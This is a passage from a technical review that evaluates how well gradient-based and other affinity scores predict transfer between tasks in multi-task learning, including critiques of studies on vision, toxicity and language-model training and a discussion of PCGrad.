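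Standley and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One was to train every pair and average the results to estimate larger groups, much as Fifty and colleagues average affinities. In the three-objective example, this method predicts a loss of 0.5 for A in both cases, but on the vision tasks it chose groups that always performed about as well as the best possible ones. This was a fairly easy test, though, because they had already trained 20 of the 36 candidate networks in full and had to estimate only the other 16.

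The other shortcut was to train every candidate network briefly and use its early loss. After one pass through 20% of the data, the early loss had a correlation of 0.49 with the final loss in the small-network setting. This saved about 95% of the training time, compared with 45% for averaging pairs, but the chosen groups tended to be worse. It also requires a brief run for every subset, so averaging pairs takes less compute when there are many tasks.

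### Fitting a linear model to sampled groups

A third approach is to train a random sample of groups and use the results to predict the rest. Li, Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models*, did this for one target task with k possible partners. They drew random sets of partners, all of the same size, and trained a network on the target together with each set. They then gave each partner i a score θᵢ and chose the scores so that their sum matched the target's held-out loss as closely as possible:

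$$\text{predicted loss with partners } S = \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

A lower score means a more helpful partner task. If the predicted loss for an untested group is higher than the target's single-task loss, the model predicts negative transfer.

In one experiment, each task was to predict whether people in a given US state earned more than $50,000 a year. Li and colleagues trained 400 networks on groups of five partner states drawn from 50, then tested the predictions on other groups. The F1 score, which combines the share of predicted cases that are correct with the share of actual cases found, averaged 0.82 over four target states. Across 16 targets, including language tasks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was about 0.8. Li and colleagues report an F1 score four times that of existing approximations, including averages of pairwise scores.

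This is good evidence that additive scores can predict group results, but it required training 400 networks for a single target. Training that target with each possible partner in turn would have taken only 50.

The method's theoretical guarantee is also limited. It implies that the number of groups needed grows only slightly faster than the number of partners, but also with the fourth power of the group size, which is a factor of 10,000 for groups of ten. The more encouraging figure of at most eight groups per possible partner comes from experiments. The guarantee also concerns how quickly the scores approach the best linear fit, which may itself be poor.

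In the three-objective example with C's target at (3, 0), A's loss is 0.5 with either partner alone and 0 with both. A model that adds up the partners' scores can't fit this, because each score would have to be 0.5 and the two would have to sum to zero. Li and colleagues note that the model could include terms for pairs of partners, but fitting it would then take a number of training runs proportional to k².

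The scores also apply only to groups of the size used to fit them. The formula has no constant term, so the partners' scores have to account for the target's entire loss. A model fitted to groups of five would predict about twice the loss for a typical group of ten.

### Grad-TAG

Grad-TAG is the method from *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity* that estimates group results from a single jointly trained network. Its first-order approximation assumes that further training on a group would move the parameters only a short way, from θ* to W. For an input x, the network's output f is then approximately linear in that move:

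$$f_W(x) \approx f_{\theta^*}(x) + \nabla f_{\theta^*}(x) \cdot (W - \theta^*)$$

The method has four steps:

1. Train a network on all the tasks together.
2. For each training example, compute the gradient of the output, and use a random projection to compress it. In the main experiment, this reduced 683,370 numbers to 200.
3. For each sampled group, estimate W by fitting a logistic regression to that group's examples, with the compressed gradients as inputs. This replaces the training of a network.
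4. Use the estimated parameters to predict each task's performance, and average the predictions over several networks from the first step.

The method can estimate the matrix for pairs directly. For larger groups, it defines the affinity between tasks i and j as the average performance of i over all sampled groups that contain both. The main experiment used 2,000 groups of ten tasks.

The linear approximation was accurate in tests. When fine-tuning moved the parameter vector by up to 10% of its length, the squared error in the output was at most about 3.5%. On two of the datasets, 94% of the networks fine-tuned on random groups stayed within that 10% distance.

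The main test had 100 tasks, each to identify the members of one community in a social network. Compared with affinities from fully trained networks, Grad-TAG's group affinities had an error of 2.7% and took about 3% of the computation, though GPU hours fell by only about a factor of five. For pairs, the error was 5.7%. On a larger graph with 500 tasks, Grad-TAG estimated all the pairwise affinities in 112 GPU hours, while full training would have taken more than 8,000.

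The 2.7% is the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared true values, so the typical error is its square root, about 16% of the typical true value. For pairs, the typical error is about 24%.

The values are also raw performance scores, with no single-task baseline subtracted. Suppose the true scores average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Guessing 0.5 for every entry would give an error of only 1% by this measure, but the guesses would contain no information about which tasks belong together. A low error therefore doesn't show that the method ranks partners correctly or detects negative transfer.

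Its groupings provide some separate evidence that the scores are useful. Training one network for each group beat single-task training by 2.1% on the social-network tasks and by 1.9% when fine-tuning a language model on 100 different instructions. The best of the slower grouping methods did about as well.

### Matrices for language models

Several recent studies have built transfer matrices for language models by training a model on one task and testing it on others. *Donors and Recipients* (Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues, 2025) did this with four multiple-choice benchmarks in 11 languages, or 44 combinations of task and language. They fine-tuned nine models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on each combination separately and measured how accuracy changed on all the others. In the table, "harm" means a drop in accuracy of at least one percentage point.

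| Tested on | Average change | Share improved | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, another language | +1.25 points | 66.4% | 7.1% |
| Another task, same language | +0.81 points | 56.9% | 11.4% |
| Another task, another language | +0.78 points | 57.7% | 9.5% |

As with surface normals, the effects were asymmetric. Training on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, helped the other tasks most, but TruthfulQA benefited least from training on them. Training on any of the other tasks improved results on Global-MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but training on Global-MMLU barely helped the others. Part of TruthfulQA's effect on other tasks may be an artefact, because the researchers trained on its full text but only on the answers for the other benchmarks.

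The choice of target explained 41% of the variation in the results, compared with 10% for the choice of training task. Some targets improved after almost any training. Broad patterns held across models, such as strong gains for Spanish and weak ones for Bengali, but the exact ranking of targets differed. In a smaller test, Dymkiewicz and colleagues compared LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, with fine-tuning the whole model. The two methods' results had a correlation of 0.83, but they agreed on whether a target got better or worse in only about 67% of cases.

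Studies of reinforcement learning have found transfer between quite different skills. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on logic puzzles improved performance by 13.3% on cognition tasks and 9.1% on graph problems. Rewards rose sharply at the start of training as the models learned the required answer format. If the test tasks use the same format, learning it could account for some of the apparent transfer.

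*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that performance in mathematics, code and science improved substantially with training on other domains. The paper attributes this to the model having already seen a lot of such material, so that reinforcement learning mainly brought out existing abilities. Scores improved consistently on easier benchmarks, but little or not at all on harder ones in the same domains. Measured transfer between the same two domains can therefore be large or negligible, depending on the benchmark.

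The reward can matter as much as the domain. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the prompts and the reward separately. Training on chat prompts, with a second model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with automatically checked answers. But open-ended answers improved much less with an automatic checker, whatever the prompts. A transfer matrix that changes the prompts and the reward together can't separate their effects.

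In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both a transfer matrix and gradient cosines. They trained a small language model on each of six domains, using 1,000 problems at a time. Training on questions about tables raised accuracy by 14.6 percentage points in simulation, which means predicting a program's inputs or outputs without running it. Training on mathematics raised simulation accuracy by only 5.0 points.

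The cosines, which came from separate runs on all six domains, showed a similar pattern. Gradients for table questions had positive cosines with those for simulation, science and logic, while gradients for mathematics and code had negative cosines with those for nearly every other domain. Almost all were between −0.15 and 0.15. The cosines ranked the domains better than they predicted harm, since training on mathematics still improved simulation.

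Yang and colleagues then used the cosines and a measure of how much the model was still learning from each domain to decide what to train on next. Average accuracy rose from 31.8% with random sampling to 33.9% for one model, and from 29.2% to 31.3% for another. The method sampled mathematics and code less often, yet average scores rose on three of the four mathematics and code benchmarks for the first model and on all four for the second.

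The baseline for all these entries is the model before training, as in the last row of the two-parameter table, so they don't measure what one domain loses by sharing a model with another. A positive entry doesn't show that a jointly trained model would beat a specialist. Yang and colleagues came closer to that comparison by training a model on a random mixture of all six domains, and it beat every single-domain model on every domain. But the mixture drew on 1,000 problems from each domain, so the mixed model appears to have had about six times as much training data as each specialist.

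## How well the scores predict final transfer

A score can predict transfer in several senses, and it may succeed in one and fail in another. The strictest test is the correlation over all pairs of tasks, where a higher score should mean a larger transfer gain whichever task is the target. An engineer who has already chosen the target needs only a correct ranking of its possible partners, or just the name of the best one. To detect interference, the score must predict whether the target will do better or worse with a partner than alone. A ranking is not enough for this, because even the best partner may do harm.

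### Six scores on five vision tasks

In *It's a Match!*, Azorin and colleagues tested the gradient cosine, lookahead affinity and four other scores on the five indoor-scene tasks that Standley and colleagues had used. They trained a network on each pair of tasks and compared its results with those of single-task networks of half the capacity. Each task had four possible partners, so there were 20 transfer gains to predict.

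The other four scores don't use gradients from joint training:

- **Taxonomy distance** is how far apart two tasks are in the tree of task similarities from the original Taskonomy study.
- **Attribution similarity** compares which parts of an image the two single-task networks rely on.
- **Representation similarity** compares which images the two single-task networks treat as alike.
- **Label injection**, which the paper introduces, gives the target's network the partner's correct answers as an extra input and measures how much the target's test loss falls.

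| Score | Correlation over all 20 gains | Average rank correlation | Best partner found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy distance | 0.08 | 0.20 | 2 of 5 |
| Attribution similarity | 0.08 | 0.27 | 1 of 5 |
| Representation similarity | −0.15 | 0.20 | 1 of 5 |
| Label injection | 0.47 | 0.47 | 4 of 5 |
| Gradient cosine | −0.08 | 0.40 | 1 of 5 |
| Lookahead affinity | −0.02 | 0.27 | 0 of 5 |

The poor result in the lookahead row is not due to a sign error. The paper's main text defines the lookahead score as the loss after the trial step divided by the loss before it, so lower would be better and every correlation would have the wrong sign. However, the appendix defines the score as one minus that ratio. The published scores lie around 0, as the appendix's definition implies, and recalculating the correlation from them gives −0.02 again.

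Twenty gains are too few to show that either gradient score is useless. A true correlation of 0.35 could easily produce a measured value of −0.08 or −0.02. The correlations for single targets are even less certain because each is computed from only four partners. For lookahead affinity they range from −0.66 to 0.97, and a correlation across four points has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level.

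The cosine did better at ranking. Its average Kendall rank correlation was 0.40. This correlation is the share of partner pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order, so the cosine ordered 70% of pairs correctly on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

It was still a bad guide to the best partner. Choosing each target's partner by the cosine gives an average gain of 0.8%, and choosing by lookahead affinity gives 0.7%. A random partner gives 4.7% and the best partner 31.9%. Both scores paired keypoints with edges, as affinity grouping had done for Fifty and colleagues, when surface normals would have helped each of them far more. (The correlation of 0.93 that Fifty and colleagues report for chosen partners is no counterexample, since its calculation leaves out the scores.)

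The gradient scores were also poor at detecting harm. All ten average cosines were positive, from 0.004 to 0.084, yet 12 of the 20 gains were negative. The highest cosine was between depth and normals, and both tasks did worse when trained together than alone. Lookahead affinity was negative in three of the 12 harmful cases and none of the other eight.

Label injection looks much better, partly for reasons specific to these tasks. Normals were the best partner for all four of the other targets, so always choosing normals would have made the same four choices. For keypoints, label injection had a correlation of 0.95 with the gains but a rank correlation of 0, because it correctly gave normals a very high score but put the other three partners in reverse order.

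Label injection can also give a high score to a task whose labels are useful as input but not as a training target. Access to the correct normals improved depth estimation by 66%, but training on normals made it 0.45% worse. Label injection also saves no computation. It requires training five single-task networks and 20 injected ones, which takes 25 units of computation if a half-size network counts as one. Training all five single-task networks and all ten full-size pairs, which gives the true gains, also takes 25 units.

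Azorin and colleagues computed the cosine and lookahead affinity separately in each two-task network while it trained, so these scores required 20 units. They came from the same networks whose results they were supposed to predict, as in the English–French comparison for translation, which should have made prediction easier. But Azorin and colleagues took only one reading per epoch (a pass through the training data), or 50 in all, and Fifty and colleagues had found that infrequent readings made affinity less useful.

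### Cosine and transfer over one joint step

In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked at individual training steps. They used DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles. They had two separate target tasks, recognizing paintings and recognizing quick sketches from a drawing game. The other four styles together formed the auxiliary task.

For each target, the experiment trained a network on that target alone for 25,000 steps. From that point, it took many alternative joint steps, each with a different batch of data, and varied the weight of the auxiliary loss from 1/16 to 1. It then compared the target's validation performance after each joint step with its performance after a step on the target alone.

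Jiang and colleagues found no strong relationship between the cosine and this one-step gain. Negative transfer was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed closely. They fitted a cubic curve to the points and reported no correlation coefficient. Since most of the cosines were close to zero, the ends of the curve depend on relatively few points.

This is good evidence against accepting or rejecting each auxiliary step by its cosine, but weaker evidence about how to choose tasks. The two tasks stay the same in each comparison, so the cosine varies only because the batches do. With 48 images per batch, much of that variation is noise. Pairs of tasks with a higher average cosine could still transfer better.

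The experiment also shows a limit of the gradient cosine that more data wouldn't remove. When Jiang and colleagues trained fully on both tasks, the auxiliary task helped with paintings at low weights and hurt at high ones. They call this weak negative transfer, because a better weight avoids it. For the quick sketches, the auxiliary task hurt at every weight they tried, which they call strong negative transfer. Multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change the direction of its gradient, so at any given point in training the cosine is the same for every weight and can't predict that a task will help at some weights and hurt at others.

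The paper's own method mostly measures transfer instead of predicting it. It trains one copy of the network on the target task and another on both tasks, averages the two copies' parameters in whatever proportion works best on validation data, and repeats. On a set of three indoor-scene tasks, this improved on single-task training by an average of 4.03%, compared with 0.30% for ordinary joint training and 0.09% for a method that relies on the gradient cosine. Merging the copies too often made the method less effective. The paper's explanation is that a short trial may not reveal harmful updates, which is also a reason to distrust a one-step trial.

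### Calibrating scores on a few measured groups

Ayman and colleagues compared scores on four datasets: nine face attributes from CelebA, seven time series from an electricity transformer, ten tests of whether peptides bind to a molecule, and passenger numbers on ten bus routes. The table shows the correlation between each score and the measured transfer gains. ETAP, their full method, starts from the first-order affinity, which needs no trial steps.

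| Score | Predicting gains in | Faces | Transformer | Peptides | Buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookahead affinity | Pairs | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Grad-TAG | Pairs | 0.09 | −0.27 | 0.28 | −0.22 |
| First-order affinity | Pairs | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Lookahead affinity | Groups | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| ETAP with ten measured groups | Groups | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

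For pairs, even the best correlation, 0.47, accounts for only 22% of the variation in gains.

Grad-TAG's results seem inconsistent with the errors of 2.7% and 5.7% in *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity*, partly because those errors are for raw performance after joint training, not for gains over a single-task baseline. Ayman and colleagues also compared Grad-TAG's averages over random groups with gains in pairs, and a partner's effect in a group can differ greatly from its effect in a pair, as the three-objective example showed.

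ETAP predicts gains in groups much better because it learns from some real outcomes:

1. Train one network on all the tasks, and compute the first-order affinity for every pair.
2. For each task in a group, average the affinities onto it from the other members.
3. Train a few groups in full, and measure each member's gain over its single-task baseline.
4. Fit a smooth curve that converts average affinities into gains.
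5. Fit a correction for the remaining errors, based on which tasks are in the group.

A group of four tasks supplies four gains, so ten groups can provide several dozen examples to learn from. The correction can account for a task that helps almost every group it joins, which an average of pairwise affinities may miss. It raised the correlation from 0.31 to 0.45 for faces and from 0.36 to 0.50 for peptides.

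On the transformer data, nearly all the improvement came from the curve, which gave a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.45 for a straight line. The paper attributes this to non-linear relationships between tasks. Another possibility is that the curve partly fits differences between target series. Suppose one series usually has affinities near 0.1 and gains 20% with any partner, while another has affinities near 0.3 and always loses 5%. A curve could predict both results without distinguishing better partners from worse ones.

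The linear model that Li, Nguyen and Zhang fitted to sampled groups uses only group membership, so comparing it with ETAP gives a better idea of what the affinities contribute. With the same 21 to 37 measured groups, ETAP had a correlation of 0.57 for faces, against 0.49 for the linear model. The correlations were 0.64 against 0.35 for the transformer, 0.62 against 0.57 for peptides and 0.77 against 0.67 for buses. The affinities and the curve therefore helped on every dataset, though only slightly for peptides. ETAP's 0.64 for the transformer is puzzling, because it had reached 0.84 there with fewer measured groups.

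The same comparison tested whether the methods could predict if a gain would be positive or negative. ETAP's F1 score was 0.94 for peptides and 0.70 for faces, but 0.31 for the transformer, where it often got the sign wrong despite a correlation of 0.64. A high F1 can also be misleading, because if 90% of gains were positive, predicting a positive gain every time would score 0.95.

Better predictions usually, but not always, led to better groups. With four networks for the transformer series, ETAP's groups had a total loss of 3.89, compared with 4.20 for one joint network and 3.82 for the optimal groups. With four networks for the peptide tasks, its groups did no better than training all the tasks together. With only two networks, lookahead affinity found better groups than ETAP for both faces and buses.

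### Toxicity tests and the shared-input requirement

The strongest result for the cosine comes from *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, in which Jasper Zhang and Bryan Cheng studied Tox21, a set of 12 laboratory tests for toxicity. They trained a separate network on each test and on each of the 66 pairs of tests, with three random seeds. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random toxic molecule above a random harmless one. The benefit of a pair is the AUC after joint training minus the average AUC of the two single-task networks.

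The cosine correlated with this benefit at 0.71. Pairs with a cosine above 0.05 gained 2.3% on average, and 78% of them benefited. Pairs below 0.02 lost 1.8% on average, and 31% benefited. The 66 pairs involve only 12 tasks, so they are not independent, and the paper's p-value of less than 10⁻⁸ overstates the certainty. Even allowing for that, the relationship is much stronger than the one in the vision benchmark.

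The benefit is an average over the two tasks, so it can be positive even when one of them gets worse. Keypoints and normals in the vision benchmark would count as a beneficial pair, although normals lost 14%. A cosine that predicts the average well could still fail to predict negative transfer on one task.

### Does the 0.10 threshold fit?

Zhang and Cheng recommend training two tasks together only if their cosine is at least 0.10. They report that this threshold avoids 77% of harmful pairs and keeps 85% of beneficial ones. Raising it to 0.15 reduces the share of beneficial pairs kept to 72%.

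These percentages are hard to reconcile with the cosines elsewhere in the paper. For these percentages to hold, most of the beneficial Tox21 pairs would need cosines above 0.15. But in a dataset that combines eight of the Tox21 tests with eight tests of how the body handles a drug, the average cosine was 0.054 between toxicity tests, 0.044 between the other eight, and 0.008 between tests of different kinds. For a dataset of drug side effects, the highest cosine the paper lists is 0.142.

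The paper uses several datasets, so the threshold results may come from networks with generally higher cosines. If so, the 0.10 threshold wouldn't carry over to other networks. Batch noise alone would also make the threshold unreliable across networks, since the same two tasks could fall below 0.10 with small batches and above it with large ones.

### What happens when tasks share fewer inputs

Zhang and Cheng's main claim is that gradients show how tasks are related only if the tasks share training inputs. Chemists rarely run every test on every molecule, so two tasks may have labels for mostly different molecules. The paper defines overlap as the number of molecules labeled for both tasks divided by the number labeled for at least one.

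To test the claim, the researchers reduced the overlap in the side-effects data and checked how well the cosines matched the correlations between the tasks' labels. The match was 0.79 at full overlap, 0.70 at 50%, 0.53 at 40%, 0.25 at 30% and 0.15 at 10%. They conclude that the signal is unreliable below about 30% overlap and reliable above 40%.

But the experiment never measured transfer. The cosine's correlation of 0.71 with the benefit of joint training comes from tasks with full overlap, and the paper doesn't repeat that test at lower overlap. The yardstick also gets worse as overlap falls, since the correlation between two tasks' labels has to come from the molecules they share. Zhang and Cheng attribute half of the decline to this. (The numbers also raise a question about the data. The side-effects dataset has 351 pairs of tasks and a correlation of 0.94 in the paper's main results,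 while the overlap results list 66 pairs and start at 0.79.)

Cosines should match label correlations when inputs overlap. In the kernel formula from the section on lookahead affinity, the dot product of two gradients adds up products of the tasks' errors over pairs of examples, weighted by how strongly each pair is linked. An example is usually strongly linked to itself, so a molecule with labels for both tasks contributes a large term, which is positive when the two errors have the same sign. Tasks with correlated labels tend to have correlated errors. Without shared molecules, those terms disappear and the match with label correlations weakens, but the terms that link different molecules, which are the ones that matter for new data, remain.

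### The proof sketch

The paper also gives a proof that when the tasks' samples don't overlap, the cosine contains no information about how the tasks are related. It argues that gradients from separate samples are independent once the network's parameters are fixed, so any similarity between them must come from differences in the inputs.

This confuses the noise in the gradients with the gradients themselves. Separate samples make the noise independent, but the true gradients still depend on the tasks.

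The cosine between two objectives' gradients can distinguish conflict from agreement even when the objectives share no data. In the two-parameter example, suppose A's target is unknown, and loss A is half the average squared distance to 100 data points scattered around (1, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. Loss B uses 100 different points scattered around (−1, 0). At the origin, each gradient is minus the average of that objective's points, so the cosine is about −0.99. If B's points were scattered around (1, 0) instead, the cosine would be about 0.99.

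The paper also gives a formula for how the match should depend on overlap, here written α:

$$r = \rho_{\max}\,\frac{\alpha\,\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\alpha\,\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

Here ρ_max is the match at full overlap, and the two variances describe the signal from shared examples and the noise from the rest. With Zhang and Cheng's fitted value, the curve is steepest at zero overlap and flattens from there, although they describe it as S-shaped and steepest at about 30%. It reaches 21% of its maximum at 10% overlap, 50% at 30% and 70% at 50%, so the formula gives no reason to expect a sharp threshold. They acknowledge that the threshold is empirical and may differ in other fields.

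Different inputs still make gradient comparisons hard to interpret. If one task has only small molecules and another only large ones, their gradients may differ because of the molecules rather than the objectives. The shared-input requirement is best read as a warning about confusing these two causes.

### Prediction without shared inputs

In *OmniTaskonomy*, Ge, Qin and colleagues (2026) showed that the cosine can predict transfer between tasks with different data. They trained BAGEL, a model that both generates images and answers questions about them, on one of 19 image-generation tasks, such as producing a depth map, and then on general questions about images. They measured how much the first stage changed the model's accuracy on various visual skills, compared with training on the questions alone.

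The cosines were computed in the original model, before any of this training, so they are forecasts, unlike the cosines in the vision benchmark. Across 133 combinations of a generation task and a skill, their correlation with the change in accuracy was 0.53. Averaging over the generation tasks gave a correlation of 0.80 across the seven skills.

The forecasts have limits. With seven points, a correlation has to exceed 0.75 to be significant, so 0.80 is only just significant. Some skills were also easier to improve than others. For example, 12 of the 19 generation tasks significantly improved counting, but none improved reading text. The cosine may therefore be better at identifying skills that are easy to improve than at finding the right generation task for a given skill. Ge and colleagues also used only the parameters of certain normalisation layers, which they chose because gradients aligned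 most strongly there in two earlier tests.

The two stages ran one after the other, so the outcome is sequential transfer, and the 0.53 may not carry over to joint training. In a separate test with matched pairs of tasks, mixing the two kinds of training from the start gave weaker or less stable gains.

Missing labels can cause problems even if shared inputs aren't strictly necessary. Millinghoffer, Bolgár and Antal (2025), in *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves*, studied 244 tasks of predicting whether a compound acts on a protein. Their counts imply that about 98% of the compound-protein pairs have no label. They report that neither gradient surgery nor task grouping works well on such data. Their alternative adds a block of one task's data, retrains the network and measures the effect on the other tasks. They found that this detects transfer better than lookahead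 affinity does, but it takes much more computation. The study doesn't isolate the effect of overlap, however, because having few labels also makes gradients noisier.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Measure | Outcome | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azorin and colleagues | Gradient cosine | Each task's gain in a pair | 5 vision tasks | r = −0.08 |
| Azorin and colleagues | Lookahead affinity | Each task's gain in a pair | 5 vision tasks | r = −0.02 |
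| Azorin and colleagues | Label injection | Each task's gain in a pair | 5 vision tasks | r = 0.47 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Gradient cosine | Target's gain after one joint step | 2 image targets | No strong relationship |
| Ayman and colleagues | Lookahead affinity | Each task's gain in a pair | 4 datasets | r = 0.10 to 0.43 |
| Ayman and colleagues | Grad-TAG | Each task's gain in a pair | 4 datasets | r = −0.27 to 0.28 |
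| Ayman and colleagues | First-order affinity | Each task's gain in a pair | 4 datasets | r = 0.32 to 0.47 |
| Ayman and colleagues | ETAP, ten measured groups | Each task's gain in a group | 4 datasets | r = 0.45 to 0.84 |
| Zhang and Cheng | Gradient cosine | Average gain of a pair | 12 toxicity tests | r = 0.71 |
| Ge and colleagues | Gradient cosine before training | Change in accuracy after sequential training | 19 generation tasks, 7 skills | r = 0.53 |

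The studies' results for lookahead affinity may be consistent with each other. A true correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 would fit all five datasets, given how few gains the vision benchmark had.

The gap between −0.08 and 0.71 for the cosine is harder to explain. Shared inputs can't explain it, because every image in the vision benchmark had labels for all five tasks. Sharing all inputs is therefore not enough to make the cosine a good predictor, which weakens Zhang and Cheng's claim that low overlap explains years of inconsistent results in multi-task learning.

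The vision gains differed so much within pairs of tasks that a score with one value per pair could have had a correlation of at most 0.69 with them. Averaging the two gains in each pair should therefore favour a symmetric score such as the cosine. But the cosine's correlation with the averaged published gains is −0.12, or 0.18 without depth and normals, the pair with by far the highest cosine.

The kind of task probably matters more. The toxicity tests all have yes-or-no answers about a molecule, with the same type of loss and output. The vision tasks have very different outputs, and the choice of partner accounts for 60% of the variation in their gains, mostly because normals helped so much. A cosine measures how two tasks relate, so it may miss a task that helps nearly all the others. The baselines also differed. The toxicity networks were all the same size, but the single-task networks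 in the vision benchmark had half the capacity of the joint network, so some of the gains may come from the extra capacity.

Timing is another possible explanation. Azorin and colleagues averaged the cosine over the whole run, while Zhang and Cheng averaged it over the last fifth. Averaging over the whole run could have let early agreement hide a conflict that lasted to the end of training, as in the two-parameter example. Averaging only the last ten of the 50 readings from each vision network would be an easy way to test this.

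## Why conflict during training need not cause negative transfer

Noise and poor timing may explain some of the gradient scores' weak predictions. But even a perfect measurement of conflict would predict negative transfer only if conflict causes it. The usual argument that it does has four premises:

1. When two tasks' gradients oppose each other, a training step for one raises the other's loss.
2. These increases add up over training, so the network ends with a worse training loss.
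3. A worse training loss means worse performance on held-out data.
4. Removing the conflict would therefore restore the lost performance.

### Does a step for one task raise the other's loss?

When two tasks' gradients have a negative dot product, a small step that lowers one task's loss along its own gradient raises the other's. But joint training follows the sum of the gradients, and a small enough step along that sum lowers the total loss however much the tasks disagree. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write that conflicting gradients do no harm on their own. They argue that the harm comes from a "tragic triad" of conditions: the gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and the loss curves steeply upwards along the step. The longer gradient then dominates the sum, and the curvature makes the step help the dominant task less,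 and hurt the other task more, than the gradients alone would imply.

Their method, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), is the gradient surgery that later studies of translation and metal alloys used for comparison. If the dot product of two gradients is negative, it removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

$$g_A' = g_A - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\|g_B\|^2}\, g_B$$

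It changes B's gradient in the same way and adds the two results. With more than two tasks, it goes through the other tasks in random order.

At (0, 0.5) in the two-parameter example, the gradients are (−1, 0.5) and (1, 0.5), with a cosine of −0.6. PCGrad changes them to (−0.4, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.8). Their sum is (0, 1.6) instead of (0, 1), so PCGrad only lengthens the step, and training still ends at the origin.

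PCGrad changes the direction of the step when the gradients have different lengths. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) shows that PCGrad is equivalent to reweighting the tasks at every step. For example, if A's gradient has length 10, B's has length 1 and the cosine between them is −0.5, PCGrad protects the weaker task, B, by multiplying its gradient by 6 and A's by only 1.05.

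PCGrad can also stop too soon, because it reduces two gradients to zero when they point in exactly opposite directions. At (0.5, 0) in the two-parameter example, it stops with a total loss of 1.25, while ordinary joint training continues to the origin, where the total loss is 1. Yu and colleagues prove that, for two convex losses and a small enough step size, PCGrad ends either at the minimum of the total loss or at a point where the gradients are exactly opposite. They add that batch noise makes such points unlikely in practice.

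A second theorem gives conditions under which one PCGrad step reaches a lower total loss than one ordinary step. They match the triad, but they also require a step size t of at least 2/ℓ, where ℓ is a lower limit on the curvature along the joint gradient g. If the curvature along the step is constant and equal to ℓ, an ordinary step changes the total loss by

$$-t\,\|g\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2\,\ell\,\|g\|^2$$

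This is zero at t = 2/ℓ and positive for larger steps. The theorem therefore compares PCGrad with an ordinary step so large that it no longer lowers the total loss. A smaller learning rate would also solve that problem. The convergence theorem allows a step size of at most 1 divided by the largest curvature, so no step size satisfies both theorems.

The experiments give better support. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, PCGrad learned all ten tasks in the smaller benchmark and about 70% of the 50 in the larger one. Ordinary joint training learned fewer than half the tasks in each benchmark. Separate networks for each task eventually matched PCGrad, but they needed about 2 million more samples on the smaller benchmark and about 15 million more on the larger one.

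Yu and colleagues also looked for the triad directly while a network learned to reach for a target and press a button. Curvature was high throughout the first 100 iterations. Most conflicting steps also had the required difference in gradient length at first, but that share fell when PCGrad began to solve the second task. They suggest that the triad had been holding back learning. However, a task's gradients may grow once the network starts earning rewards for it, so the fall could be a result of learning rather than its cause.

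*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a rival method, objects that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and depends heavily on the random order of its projections. This dependence suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right.

### Do the increases add up?

Two tasks can conflict at every step and still both reach a loss of zero. Take two new objectives, P and Q, with the same two parameters as before:

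$$L_P = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2, \qquad L_Q = \tfrac{1}{2}(x+y)^2$$

Both losses are zero at the origin. Joint training from (1, −2) starts with each loss at 0.5 and a gradient cosine of −0.71. With a step size of 0.1 on the summed loss, the cosine stays at −0.71 throughout, yet both losses are below 0.0003 after 100 steps. Each step for P alone would raise Q's loss, but the joint step also includes Q's gradient, which lowers Q's loss by more than P's gradient raises it.

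Conflict does slow training here. After ten steps, P's loss is 0.31, compared with 0.06 if P trains alone. A researcher who stopped at that point would find a real gap, but it would disappear with more training, unlike the gap of 0.5 in the original example with A and B.

A larger network is more likely to have a setting of its weights that suits every task. Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, prove this for linear regression. If the shared part of the model outputs at least as many numbers as there are tasks, some optimal joint solution gives every task exactly its single-task solution, so the tasks neither help nor hurt one another. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that, with n training examples and k tasks, a two-layer non-linear network with nk hidden units can fit every task perfectly. The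 theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network.

Kurin and colleagues trained a network on all 40 face attributes in CelebA without regularization (techniques such as dropout that limit overfitting). Minimizing the plain sum of the losses quickly drove each task's training loss towards its lowest possible value, so any conflict between tasks had little effect on how well the network fitted its training data.

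Larger datasets can leave a model with less spare capacity. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained deliberately small models to translate from English into French and Chinese, with 41 million and 26 million sentence pairs respectively. Giving one language more weight lowered its training loss but raised the other's. Models up to four times as deep could reach lower losses on both languages at once. A lasting trade-off between tasks is therefore possible, but it depends on the model's capacity as well as on the gradients.

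### Does a worse training loss mean worse held-out performance?

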